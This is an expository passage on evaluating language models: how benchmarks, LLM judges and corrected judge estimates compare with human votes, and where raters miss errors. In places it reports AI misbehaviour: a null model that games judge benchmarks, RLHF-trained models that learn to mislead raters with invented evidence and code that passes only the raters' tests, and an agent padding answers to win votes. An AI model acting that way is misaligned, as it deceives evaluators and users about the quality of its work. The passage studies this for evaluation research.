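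Other benchmark scores were low because of formatting. The Step-trained model scored 2.3% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from random guessing. It left out the required final line, "Answer: X", in 1,504 of 1,584 answers, an omission that a person reading them would hardly have noticed.

### Models that are close together

WildBench has a 0.95 correlation with human ratings, but the published scores suggest that voting is still needed to order closely ranked models. Ten models make 45 pairs, and WildBench puts 41 of them in the same order as the human ratings do. The other four are all pairs of models next to each other in the human ranking. There are only nine such pairs, so WildBench gets five of them right, about what chance would produce.

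In three of the four mistakes, the human ratings differ by less than 30 points, so the voters' order could be wrong too. In the fourth, voters rated the Muse-trained model 117 points above the DeepSeek-trained one, while WildBench put the DeepSeek-trained model slightly ahead.

The correlation also falls when the evaluator compares fewer, more similar models. This table uses the ratings before style control:

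| Models compared | WildBench | Overall benchmark progress |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Five highest-rated | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Five lowest-rated | 0.80 | −0.10 |

Nothing about the benchmarks has changed between the rows. Dropping the weak models removes the easy comparisons, and so does dropping the strong ones. With only five models the exact figures are unreliable, but measurement error makes a fall likely:

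observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of ratings)

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between models rather than noise. Suppose the models' true qualities have a standard deviation of 60 points and the noise has one of 20. The reliability is 60²/(60² + 20²), or 0.90. If the evaluator keeps only similar models, whose true qualities have a standard deviation of 20, the reliability falls to 0.50. The expected correlation between benchmark scores and human ratings then drops from 0.90 to 0.50, even if both measure exactly the same quality with equal reliability.

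Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) found this pattern across more than 40 benchmarks, with results up to January 2024, in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (first titled *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*). Arena's agreement with MMLU and two other benchmarks was lower for its top five models than for its top fifteen. Benchmarks generally agreed less on models that were neighbors in a ranking than on the same number of models drawn at random. The top three models were almost never the same across benchmarks.

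Comparing only a few models also makes the result unstable. Perlitz and colleagues found that the rank correlation between Arena and MT-Bench could range from 0.65 to 0.99, depending on which models they included and how many. They recommend using at least ten models, drawn at random from the whole range of quality, and reporting separate results for small groups of models that are close in rank.

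They also warn against using one cutoff for every kind of correlation. They used Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was typically about 0.2 lower than the ordinary correlation for the same data, so a benchmark could pass a cutoff of 0.8 with the ordinary correlation and fail it with Kendall's.

A narrow range of scores has the same effect in other settings. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports low correlations for a chat test on which all the models scored between 90% and 95%. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) used results from hundreds of models and found that shortened benchmarks agree better with the full versions when the models are further apart in score.

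### Which benchmarks tend to agree with people

Studies since 2024 have found anything from close agreement to none, depending on the benchmark. Scores on *LiveBench* (2024), a benchmark designed to limit contamination, had a correlation of 0.91 with Arena scores, but some models did noticeably better on one than on the other. Google's Gemini 1.5 models, for example, were stronger on Arena, perhaps because people liked their style.

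How well benchmark scores predict human ratings depends on the type of task. In *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), the correlation between the two was 0.86 for school-style exams and 0.80 for word definitions, but 0.48 for correcting grammar and 0.44 for summarizing news. The correlation for summarization was probably low partly because the score counted words shared with a reference text, as BLEU does.

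A benchmark's language also affects how well it predicts human ratings. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared benchmark scores with human votes on answers in Basque. Average scores on Basque benchmarks had rank correlations above 0.80 with the votes, and the correlation was especially strong for tests written in Basque rather than translated from English. Spanish benchmarks showed no correlation on average.

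Many such figures come from very few models. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.85 between a benchmark for audio models and users' satisfaction, and finds that 200 well-chosen items did as well as the full benchmark. But it covered only seven models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.98. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compared only three systems per language. Its authors point out that a rank correlation of 1 means only that both measures put the three systems in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in six.

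Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested far more models, running 53 of them on 56 benchmarks, but used no human ratings. After they set aside eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems, the ones for reasoning, knowledge and comprehension mostly ranked the models alike. Two reasoning tests often agreed no more closely than a reasoning test and a knowledge test did. If career advice improves with general ability, many benchmarks will correlate with it, including ones unrelated to careers. So a high correlation does not show that a benchmark measures the quality people are judging.

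The scoring method also mattered. Benchmarks that use an LLM judge tended to agree with one another even when they were supposed to measure different things, and a shared judge-based format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. WildBench may have succeeded because its prompts resemble those that people write, or because its judge gives high scores to some of the same qualities voters prefer, such as fuller answers. Either way, WildBench would be useful to the company if it only wanted to predict votes, but a preference shared by the judge and voters could mislead the company if it wanted to know whether the advice was correct.

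### When one model gets a new version

A company with a product usually wants to know whether the latest version is better than the previous one. The second half of *RSI Arena* tested whether benchmarks can predict that.

Each agent received the 213 to 276 battles involving its own model and had three more days to improve the model. The researchers then reran the benchmarks and held a new vote. NVIDIA Instruct was included in both votes without changes, so the researchers could measure each model's change in rating relative to it.

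Eight of the ten models gained on NVIDIA Instruct, and the median gain was 28 points. These figures are uncertain because NVIDIA Instruct's rating in the first round could have been off by about 100 points either way. An error in that rating would shift all ten gains by the same amount without changing which models gained more than others, so Huang and colleagues could still compare the gains with changes in benchmark progress.

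Changes in benchmark progress and changes in rating showed no clear relation. Their rank correlation was −0.19, well within what chance would produce. The DeepSeek-trained model gained 172 rating points but only 4 percentage points of benchmark progress, while the MiniMax-trained model gained 68 rating points and lost 18 percentage points of progress. Even for WildBench, the correlation between changes in score and changes in rating was only about 0.26, though WildBench still ranked the ten new models reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.79.

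Noise explains part of this. A change is the difference between two measurements, so it contains the errors of both, while the real difference between two versions is often small. By a rough calculation from the published margins of error, noise makes up less than a fifth of the variance in the first round's style-adjusted ratings but about a third of the variance in the changes. That share rises to about two-thirds without the DeepSeek-trained model, whose gain was unusually large. No benchmark could have accurately predicted changes measured that poorly, so the result is only weak evidence that benchmarks can't track improvement.

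The other reason is that a strong model usually beats a weak one at many things at once, so almost any test will show the difference, while successive versions of one model may differ in just one habit. The DeepSeek-trained model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, which helps in conversation but matters little on a multiple-choice test. The MiniMax-trained model lost its benchmark progress mainly because it stopped ending answers in the form the scoring program could read. On GPQA, the required line was missing from 1,435 of 1,584 answers, up from 80.

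Changes in answer length correlated with changes in style-adjusted rating at about 0.61, which is just short of significance at the 5% level but higher than either benchmark figure. At least one agent noticed the pattern, concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes, and encouraged longer answers. But the Step-trained model gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length, and the Astra-trained model kept its position even though its answers became much shorter.

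The correlation between overall progress and style-adjusted ratings also fell, from 0.72 in the first round to 0.30 in the second, but the real change may be smaller. The gap between the highest- and lowest-rated of the ten models had shrunk from 208 points to 132, which by itself would lower the correlation, and with ten models the difference between 0.72 and 0.30 could be due to chance.

### Safety and popularity

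A rise in human ratings is also weak evidence about safety. Huang and colleagues measured safety with StrongREJECT, which scores how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, so lower scores are safer. The MiniMax-trained model's score rose from 2.6 to 24.5 after retraining, while its human rating improved. According to its own notes, the agent did not train on its battles, so training on votes can't have caused this. The DeepSeek-, Gemini- and Muse-trained models also improved in human ratings, but they gave less help with harmful requests than before.

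The agents' instructions did not mention safety. In the first round, three of the ten models gave more harmful help than the base model they started from. In the published scores, safety on StrongREJECT had a rank correlation of only about 0.1 with human rating. As in the HUMAINE study, few of the voters' questions would have tested a model's safety.

In the Llama study, safety scores fell as benchmark scores rose. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that the safety tests may be poor. Evidence from more models suggests that "safety" covers several different qualities. Desai and colleagues found that scores on benchmarks for privacy and unsafe behavior had a strong negative correlation with capability, and that models better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Anyone predicting safety from other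 scores therefore has to specify which kind, and would do better to test it directly.

### A procedure for checking a benchmark

Suppose the company wants to replace most of its votes with a benchmark of career questions. It should first choose at least ten models, preferably twenty or more, from several developers. Some should be clearly weak or strong, and several should be about as good as the models it is choosing between. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) uses fifteen models, some close in quality and others far apart. Models of different sizes from one family add less evidence than the same number of unrelated models, because they share so much of their training. The company also needs enough votes on each model to keep the errors in the ratings small compared with the gaps between ratings.

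It should then calculate the correlation together with its margin of error. These are approximate figures for ordinary correlations:

| Number of models | Correlation needed for the 5% level | Plausible range if the observed correlation is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | −0.70 to 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 15 | 0.51 | 0.49 to 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.67 to 0.88 |

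The formula behind the table assumes that the models are independent. If several come from one family, the company can follow Desai and colleagues, who repeatedly drew whole families at random and recalculated the correlation each time. The company should also count how many pairs of closely rated models the benchmark puts in the right order, since it will have to choose between such models.

Next, the company should compare the benchmark with simpler predictors, such as a model's size, its release date or the median length of its answers. If length predicts the ratings just as well, the company can count words instead of running the benchmark. A benchmark is more useful if it improves predictions when combined with length, or if it predicts ratings among models whose answers are equally long.

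The company should keep some models out of the analysis until the end, ideally all the models from two or three developers. If it tries 20 benchmarks and keeps the one with the highest correlation, some of that correlation will be luck. So it should use the other models to choose the benchmark and fit the formula that turns scores into ratings, then use that formula to predict the ratings of the held-out models. It should measure the errors in rating points so it can compare them with the rating differences it cares about. A typical error of 60 points is acceptable for discarding bad models, but not for choosing between two that are 20 points apart.

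The last test uses pairs of older and newer versions of the same model that people have compared directly. For each pair, the company checks whether the version with the higher benchmark score also won the vote. With 20 pairs that have clear winners, a benchmark that picked at random would agree with the voters on at least 15 only about 2% of the time. Some pairs should involve the changes the company expects to make, such as a new system prompt or shorter answers, because a benchmark may detect an increase in knowledge but miss a change of tone. If the benchmark passes the earlier checks but fails this one, the company can still use it to reject weak models, but should let people choose between versions.

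## Building automatic tests that follow human preference

Most benchmarks were not designed to predict human votes, and many do it poorly. An evaluator can build one for this purpose by collecting real questions from users and having an LLM judge choose between the models' answers. The company selling career advice could then run thousands of comparisons overnight whenever it changed its model. It would still need some human votes, because LLM judges also make mistakes.

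### From MT-Bench to WildBench

An LLM judge can compare answers in pairs or score them one at a time, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) points out drawbacks of both. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models, from 45 for 10 models to 4,950 for 100. Scoring answers one at a time avoids this growth, but it can miss small differences between answers, and the scores may shift when the evaluator changes the judge.

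Scores can also look more precise than they are. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. Compared with human scores, its ten grades amounted to only three levels of quality: 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10.

AlpacaEval also appeared in 2023. It compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of one reference model, so the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the number of models. AlpacaEval's judge favored long answers, so in 2024 the developers added a length correction that works much like Arena's style control.

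Arena-Hard and WildBench followed in 2024, both using difficult prompts from real users. WildBench has the more balanced mix of prompts, with 14% creative writing, 12% reasoning and 17% requests for information, according to *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* by Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025). WildBench also had a 0.95 correlation with human ratings in the *RSI Arena* experiment.

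### How Arena-Hard was made

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, describe how they built Arena-Hard:

1. They took 200,000 prompts from Arena and removed duplicates, conversations with several turns and anything not in English.
2. A program sorted the remaining prompts by meaning into about 4,000 topics.
3. GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application.
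4. They discarded prompts with fewer than 6 points and topics with an average below 5. From the topics that were left, they picked 250 at random and drew two prompts from each.
5. Every model answers the 500 prompts. For each one, the judge writes its own answer first, then compares the model's answer with that of an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It sees each pair twice, in both orders.
6. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the judgments into a ranking. Recalculating it on random resamples of the judgments gives the margins of error.

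The filtering cost about $500. To see whether it helped, Li and colleagues applied the same steps to 150,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats with ChatGPT, and compared 250 of the selected prompts with 250 random ones. Model rankings based on the selected prompts had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the rankings from Arena's voters, compared with 0.46 for the random prompts.

The filter also determines which kinds of questions the benchmark includes. A request for a retirement toast might earn points for specificity, creativity and real-world use, but it would need three more to be included. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may favor technical subjects. Version 2.0 of Arena-Hard has 500 hard prompts on subjects such as software and mathematics and another 250 for creative writing, according to *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* by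 Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026). The career-advice company would need its own criteria, such as whether a prompt describes the person's training and savings.

### Agreement and separability

A test that follows human preference should rank models as people do and be precise enough to tell them apart. Li and colleagues measure precision by separability, the share of model pairs whose margins of error don't overlap. Suppose models A, B and C win 60%, 52% and 50% of their comparisons with the reference, each with a margin of error of 3 points. The test separates A from both B and C, but not B from C, so its separability is two-thirds.

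Their measure of agreement averages a score over all pairs of models. A pair scores 1 if the test and Arena both confidently rank the two models in the same order, −1 if they confidently rank them in opposite orders, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the test confidently ranks A above both B and C but can't separate B from C, while Arena confidently ranks A above B but C above A, the three pairs score 1, −1 and 0, and the agreement is zero.

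Li and colleagues compared three tests on 20 models, which make 190 pairs:

| Test | Separability | Agreement with Arena | Rank correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.93 |
| AlpacaEval, length-corrected | 83.2% | 82.5% | 0.92 |
| MT-Bench | 22.6% | 26.6% | 0.90 |

Judged by rank correlation alone, MT-Bench looks nearly as good as Arena-Hard. But it separates only 43 of the 190 pairs, while Arena-Hard separates 166. (Two of the agreement figures are higher than the separability figures, which the definition doesn't allow. Perhaps the averages leave out pairs that Arena itself could not separate.)

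The 98.6% correlation with human preference reported in the paper's summary comes from a narrower comparison, which uses Arena's votes on hard English prompts and applies style control to both rankings. That comparison is fair for someone who cares about hard questions and wants to ignore style. The career-advice company, whose customers may like headings, should expect a correlation closer to the 0.93 in the table, or lower.

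### Matching real questions to an answer key

*MixEval* (2024) avoids most of the need for a judge. It matches real user queries to the questions closest in meaning from a pool of existing benchmarks. A query about why bromine is liquid, for example, might be matched with the MMLU question about bromine. The resulting test has 4,000 questions, with a harder version of 1,000, and gives more weight to subjects that users often ask about.

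Liu and colleagues estimate that the test costs about 10 cents per model to run. The cost is low because the questions have known answers, so a program can mark the multiple-choice questions and a judge only has to check short answers against the key.

The matching corrects the mix of subjects but not the type of task. Someone who asks for help with a resignation letter wants a letter, but the nearest question with an answer key might be about employment law. MixEval is therefore better suited to measuring how much a model knows about the subjects users raise than to predicting which letter they would prefer.

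### How well the tests have held up

Liu and colleagues compared several of these tests with Arena's style-controlled ranking of April 2025, using 23 models:

| Test | Method of scoring | Rank correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Program checks whether the answer follows precise instructions | 0.92 |
| Arena-Hard | LLM judge | 0.91 |
| MixEval, harder version | Mostly answer key | 0.82 |
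| AlpacaEval, length-corrected | LLM judge | 0.75 |

They found that all the tests built to follow human preference had lower correlations than their developers had reported at release, especially AlpacaEval and MixEval. They suggest this is because newer, stronger models are harder to rank. That may be part of the reason, but the models they tested ranged from 10th to 119th place on Arena, so many of the comparisons should have been easy. For example, AlpacaEval scored Gemma 2 9B, in 74th place on Arena, above Llama 3.1 405B, in 22nd.

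The success of IFEval weakens the case for designing tests to imitate voters. It was designed to check whether models follow instructions about format, and it needs no judge, yet it evidently predicts votes well. Its small lead over Arena-Hard is not meaningful with only 23 models, and both tests may simply be measuring general ability.

Liu and colleagues also built a test, AlignEval, based on the idea that models that write better answers are better at recognizing them. Each model picks the better answer in 2,671 pairs and is scored against verdicts already supplied by GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so testing a new model doesn't require a judge. AlignEval's correlation with Arena was 0.86 with GPT-4o's verdicts and 0.89 with Claude's, and either version reached 0.95 when combined with IFEval. A developer could raise a model's score by training it to judge, without improving its answers.

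### Choosing the reference model

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare every model with a single reference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how much the choice of reference matters by using each of 22 models in turn as the reference, with the prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0. They also had the judges compare all 231 pairs of models directly. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's correlation, which converts easily into the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order.

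With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rankings based on one reference had an average correlation of 0.90 with the same judge's all-pairs ranking, which means about 95% of model pairs were in the same order. Their average correlation with Arena's human ranking was only 0.48, or 74% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The all-pairs ranking's correlation with Arena was only slightly higher, at 0.50, so most of the disagreement with people came from something other than the use of a single reference. Possible causes include the judge's preferences and the prompts, which were harder than most of those behind Arena's general ranking.

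Kendall's correlation usually gives lower figures than the measure Liu and colleagues used, and agreement is also harder to reach here because most of these 22 models were recent and strong. Even so, a test that ranks a quarter of model pairs differently from voters is a poor substitute for a vote when comparing two good models.

OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, was the worst choice of reference. Comparing the other models against it produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.32 with Arena's. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts were little help in ranking them. A very weak reference has the opposite problem, because almost every model beats it.

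Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the models get different results against the reference model. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the reference, compared with 61% for the mid-ranked o3 Mini. To detect a 55–45 difference with 80% power in a one-sided test, an evaluator needs 617 informative prompts. That requires 1,372 prompts in total with o3 or 1,012 with o3 Mini, both more than the 750 in Arena-Hard.

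They recommend a reference from the middle of the group being ranked, and found that a trial with ten prompts is enough to identify bad references. Often no outside reference is needed. A company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one should have the judge compare the two directly.

### What judges get wrong

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, but its errors are not random. Making more comparisons does not correct errors that consistently go in one direction.

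Some judges favor the answer shown first, and others favor the one shown second. When Liu and colleagues showed GPT-4o each pair in both orders, its two verdicts conflicted on 51% of Arena-Hard pairs and 58% of AlpacaEval pairs. GPT-4o was not allowed to declare a tie, so many of these pairs were probably close calls. Showing both orders, as Arena-Hard does, cancels this bias on average but leaves no clear winner in the pairs where the verdicts conflict.

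*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows why more judging does not fix a judge's bias. With a Llama judge and a fixed budget, choosing comparisons more cleverly raised the share of the truly best models identified from 50% to only 51%. Correcting for the judge's bias alone raised it to 61%, and doing both raised it to 82%.

Judges also reward length. Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to answer in more detail, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8, slightly below the ordinary version's 41.7.

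Many judges favor their own family of models. GPT-4 Turbo ranked GPT models slightly higher than people did, and Claude models lower. In AlignEval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first using Claude's verdicts but tenth using GPT-4o's. An earlier version of GPT-4o came second using GPT-4o's verdicts and joint seventh using Claude's.

 

Combining judges from different developers reduces this bias. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro together had a rank correlation of 0.97 with Arena, compared with 0.93 and 0.95 separately. But *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases and found that even strong ones, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were still highly susceptible to several.

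A "null model", a program that gives the same irrelevant answer to every prompt, can score highly on these tests. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that one with a specially written answer achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Keeping the prompts secret would not have prevented this, because the researchers wrote the answer without using them.

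Arena-Hard has since added style control and new prompts, but neither deals with this weakness directly. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys a more relevant change, the move toward judges that carry out explicit checks before reaching a verdict. A judge that first checks whether an answer addresses the question should be harder to fool. An evaluator can also add a contestant that gives the same answer to every prompt and see whether it loses.

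### Correcting a judge with human votes

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluations still treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or adjust them informally. A method called prediction-powered inference does better by using a small number of human votes to measure the judge's error:

corrected share = judge's share on the large set + (people's share − judge's share on the small set)

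Suppose the career-advice company has a judge compare its new version with the old one on 10,000 prompts, and the judge prefers the new version 62% of the time. On another 400 prompts, drawn at random from the same source, the company collects both a human vote and the judge's verdict:

| | People chose new | People chose old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge chose new | 180 | 60 | 240 |
| Judge chose old | 36 | 124 | 160 |
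| Total | 216 | 184 | 400 |

People chose the new version 54% of the time and the judge chose it 60%, so the judge overstated the new version's share by 6 points. Subtracting 6 points from 62% gives a corrected share of 56%.

The judge's own 62% has a margin of error of only 1 point, but it is probably wrong. The corrected 56% has a margin of 4.9 points, the same as the 54% from the votes alone. The 10,000 extra verdicts have not given the company a more precise estimate so far, because the judge's error is as hard to measure as the preference.

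The company can do better by averaging the two estimates, with a weight that depends on how closely verdicts and votes are correlated. Here the best weight is about one half. The result is 55%, plus or minus 4.2 points, which is just enough to conclude that people prefer the new version. Using votes alone, the company would have needed about 540 of them, instead of 400, to be that precise.

### How many votes a judge can save

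In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that an unbiased method of this kind can make n human labels worth at most n/(1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In the example, ρ is 0.52, so 400 votes can be worth at most about 545, however many verdicts the judge gives.

For an evenly matched pair of models and a judge that favors neither, the limit depends only on how often the judge agrees with the votes:

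| Judge's agreement with votes | ρ | Most that 100 votes can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.40 | 119 votes |
| 75% | 0.50 | 133 votes |
| 80% | 0.60 | 156 votes |
| 85% | 0.70 | 196 votes |
| 90% | 0.80 | 278 votes |

Since people often disagree with one another, few judges will agree with individual votes much more than 80% of the time.

Dorner and colleagues' main result, which concerns models at the frontier, is that a judge can save at most half the labels if its verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers. In that case, ρ² is at most one half. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge's verdict is right for 90 of the 100 answers. Even if the judge rejects all ten wrong answers, it must also reject ten right ones, so half its rejections are false alarms. With such a judge, 100 labels are worth as much as 180 labels without it.

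Without any correction, such a judge can even reverse a ranking. On true-or-false questions, for example, a model that already answers correctly wherever the judge does can improve only on the questions the judge gets wrong. Each new correct answer then contradicts the judge and lowers the model's score.

In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the possible savings in labels stayed below half except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. The limit is also looser when judging is easier than answering. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, each label could be worth up to four labels used without the judge. A company with a small, cheap model can therefore gain more from a frontier judge than a laboratory testing its newest model.

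The correction also requires the labelled examples to resemble the unlabelled ones. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) consider a judge that approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If half of a model's answers are good, the judge approves 60%. Suppose the labelled set comes from an older model with only 25% good answers. The judge approves 45% of those, which is 20 points too high. Subtracting those 20 points from the new model's 60% gives 40% instead of the true 50%.

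Lee and colleagues use the judge's two error rates instead:

true share = (judge's share + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the share of good answers the judge approves and q₀ the share of bad ones it rejects. The example gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.90 − 1), or 50%. This correction works as long as the error rates stay the same, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that they may differ between the models being compared, for example if one model's mistakes are more persuasive.

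The formula can also be less precise than counting votes alone. When Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on Arena data, it was less precise with every one, though the gap was smaller with stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6. The safest plan for the career-advice company is to draw the prompts for human voting at random from the ones the judge sees, collect fresh votes for each new version, and use the weighted average.

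### Choosing questions that predict satisfaction

Another approach keeps ordinary benchmark questions and looks for the ones that best predict what people like. *Putting HUMANS first* tried this with voice assistants. A set of 200 items from a pool of about 16,000 matched the full benchmark's 0.85 correlation with users' satisfaction, which users rated after ten-minute conversations.

The researchers had chosen those items to reproduce the full benchmark's scores, without using the satisfaction ratings. The result therefore shows that most of the benchmark was redundant, not that the 200 items were especially close to what users wanted. The researchers then weighted the items to predict the satisfaction ratings. With 100 items, the correlation rose to 0.98.

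That figure is too optimistic because only seven models had ratings, and each correlation covered all seven, including the six used to fit the weights. Fitting 100 weights to six models almost guarantees a close fit. The researchers acknowledge that the absolute figures are inflated and rely on comparisons between methods instead.

Users' comments suggest that no weighting of the test items can fully make up for a quality the items don't measure. Dissatisfied users complained most often about robotic speech (43%), followed by stilted conversation (19%) and long-windedness (17%). Only 9% mentioned poor speech recognition. If no item in the pool measures how natural a voice sounds, the weights can reflect it only through other qualities that correlate with it.

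### When the voters are wrong

All these methods treat human preference as the standard, so a test that matches votes perfectly will also reproduce the voters' mistakes. Liu and colleagues say that Arena is not a true gold standard, because of possible biases and the opaque way it collects data, but they use it for lack of a better alternative.

Choosing a judge by how often it agrees with human votes can also favor one that is worse at mathematics. Arena's voters chose the right answer on only 74% of the mathematics questions where one answer was right and the other wrong, so a judge that was always right would agree with them no more often than that. A judge that made mistakes but shared the voters' preference for confident explanations could agree with them more often.

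Prediction-powered inference doesn't solve this, because it corrects the judge toward whatever labels the evaluator supplies. If those labels are votes, it removes the judge's disagreements with voters, even where the judge was right. Dorner and colleagues point out that crowdworkers can be biased too, in which case their labels need correcting against better ones. Customers' votes are the better label for the tone of a career adviser's answer, but to check what the answer says about the entry requirements for nursing, the company needs someone to look them up.

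## Testing what raters cannot see

Voters judge the two texts on the screen, and much of what matters to the company selling career advice doesn't show there. A false statement looks just like a true one, and an unpaid voter comparing two career answers has little reason to take a few minutes to check the entry requirements for nursing on a college's website. A mistake in line 200 of a program goes unnoticed unless somebody reads that far. Voters can see flattery, but they tend to enjoy it. Dangerous advice may come up in one conversation in a thousand, so most voters never see it. When a model works as an agent that edits files or sends emails, the user may read only its closing summary.

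### Confident wording and unnoticed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had two groups of paid raters judge the same 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group looked for ten kinds of error, including false statements, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. The other gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, by whatever standard they liked. Refusals lowered the overall score most. False statements and misrepresentations of the material in the prompt lowered it far less.

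This could mean that raters forgive false statements or don't notice them. It could also partly reflect noise. Raters agreed less about false statements than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), and unreliable marks make an error's effect on the score look smaller than it is.

In a second, more telling experiment, hidden instructions made the models answer either assertively or cautiously, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Raters missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. They also reported more false statements in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased judges. The models are also very old now.

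Adding a question about accuracy to the rating form may not help much. When Hosking and colleagues replaced an answer with one to a different prompt, raters rightly called it irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, perhaps because their bad impression affected their other ratings. HUMAINE's raters mostly declared a tie when asked about trust and safety.

### Training a model on approval

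Developers also use human judgments to train models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT. They train a second model to predict which answers people will approve of, then train the chat model to produce answers that the second model predicts people will approve of. If people approve of some wrong answers, the chat model may learn to produce more of them.

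Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. The raters judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

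| Task | Source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate before | Raters' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading | Ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | Two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training than before. In the second row, raters ended up doing worse than chance. Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after training on Arena votes, raters accepted 46.7% of the earlier answers and 70.2% of the later ones. The trained models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed the raters' tests but failed harder ones.

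The programming result is partly a product of the experiment's design. Wen and colleagues had noticed that raters tried only two or three simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. A model trained that way will neglect the other tests. The first row is stronger evidence because the reward came from ordinary Arena votes and was not designed to encourage deception. Both models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models. Its direction is still a problem for evaluators, because votes may be least reliable for the models trained most heavily on them.

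### Fact-checking Arena's answers

Arena has since measured how far votes diverge from factual accuracy in current models. In July 2026 it introduced a ranking that combines votes with factuality. A program extracts the statements in each answer that can be checked on the web, and search agents estimate the probability that each one is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins a "factuality battle". Arena then fits one set of Bradley–Terry ratings to the votes and the factuality results, with a default weight of 25% on factuality.

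The agents checked more than 2 million statements. In ordinary text battles, 87% of the statements were true, and the average answer contained five. If errors were randomly distributed, about half of five-statement answers would contain at least one error (0.87⁵ is 0.50). Errors probably cluster in difficult answers, so the actual share should be lower, but voters must still see false statements often.

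Models that people liked were only slightly more factual than others, and Arena calls preference and factuality "largely orthogonal", meaning nearly unrelated. Most of the top-voted models lost points as the weight on factuality rose. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell sharply, while OpenAI's models rose or held steady. Answers to legal and government questions were the least accurate, which is a problem for a company whose customers ask about notice periods.

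The weak relation doesn't prove that voters ignore errors, because the scoring also contributes to it. An answer with nine true statements and one false one averages 90% and loses to an answer with a single true statement, even if the user needed those nine. Arena's scoring never penalizes an answer for making no checkable claims, so only the votes can count against unhelpfulness. The average also gives a wrong notice period the same weight as a wrong founding date. Still, Hosking and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with hired raters and much weaker models, so the gap between preference and accuracy is unlikely to come from Arena's method alone.

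### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

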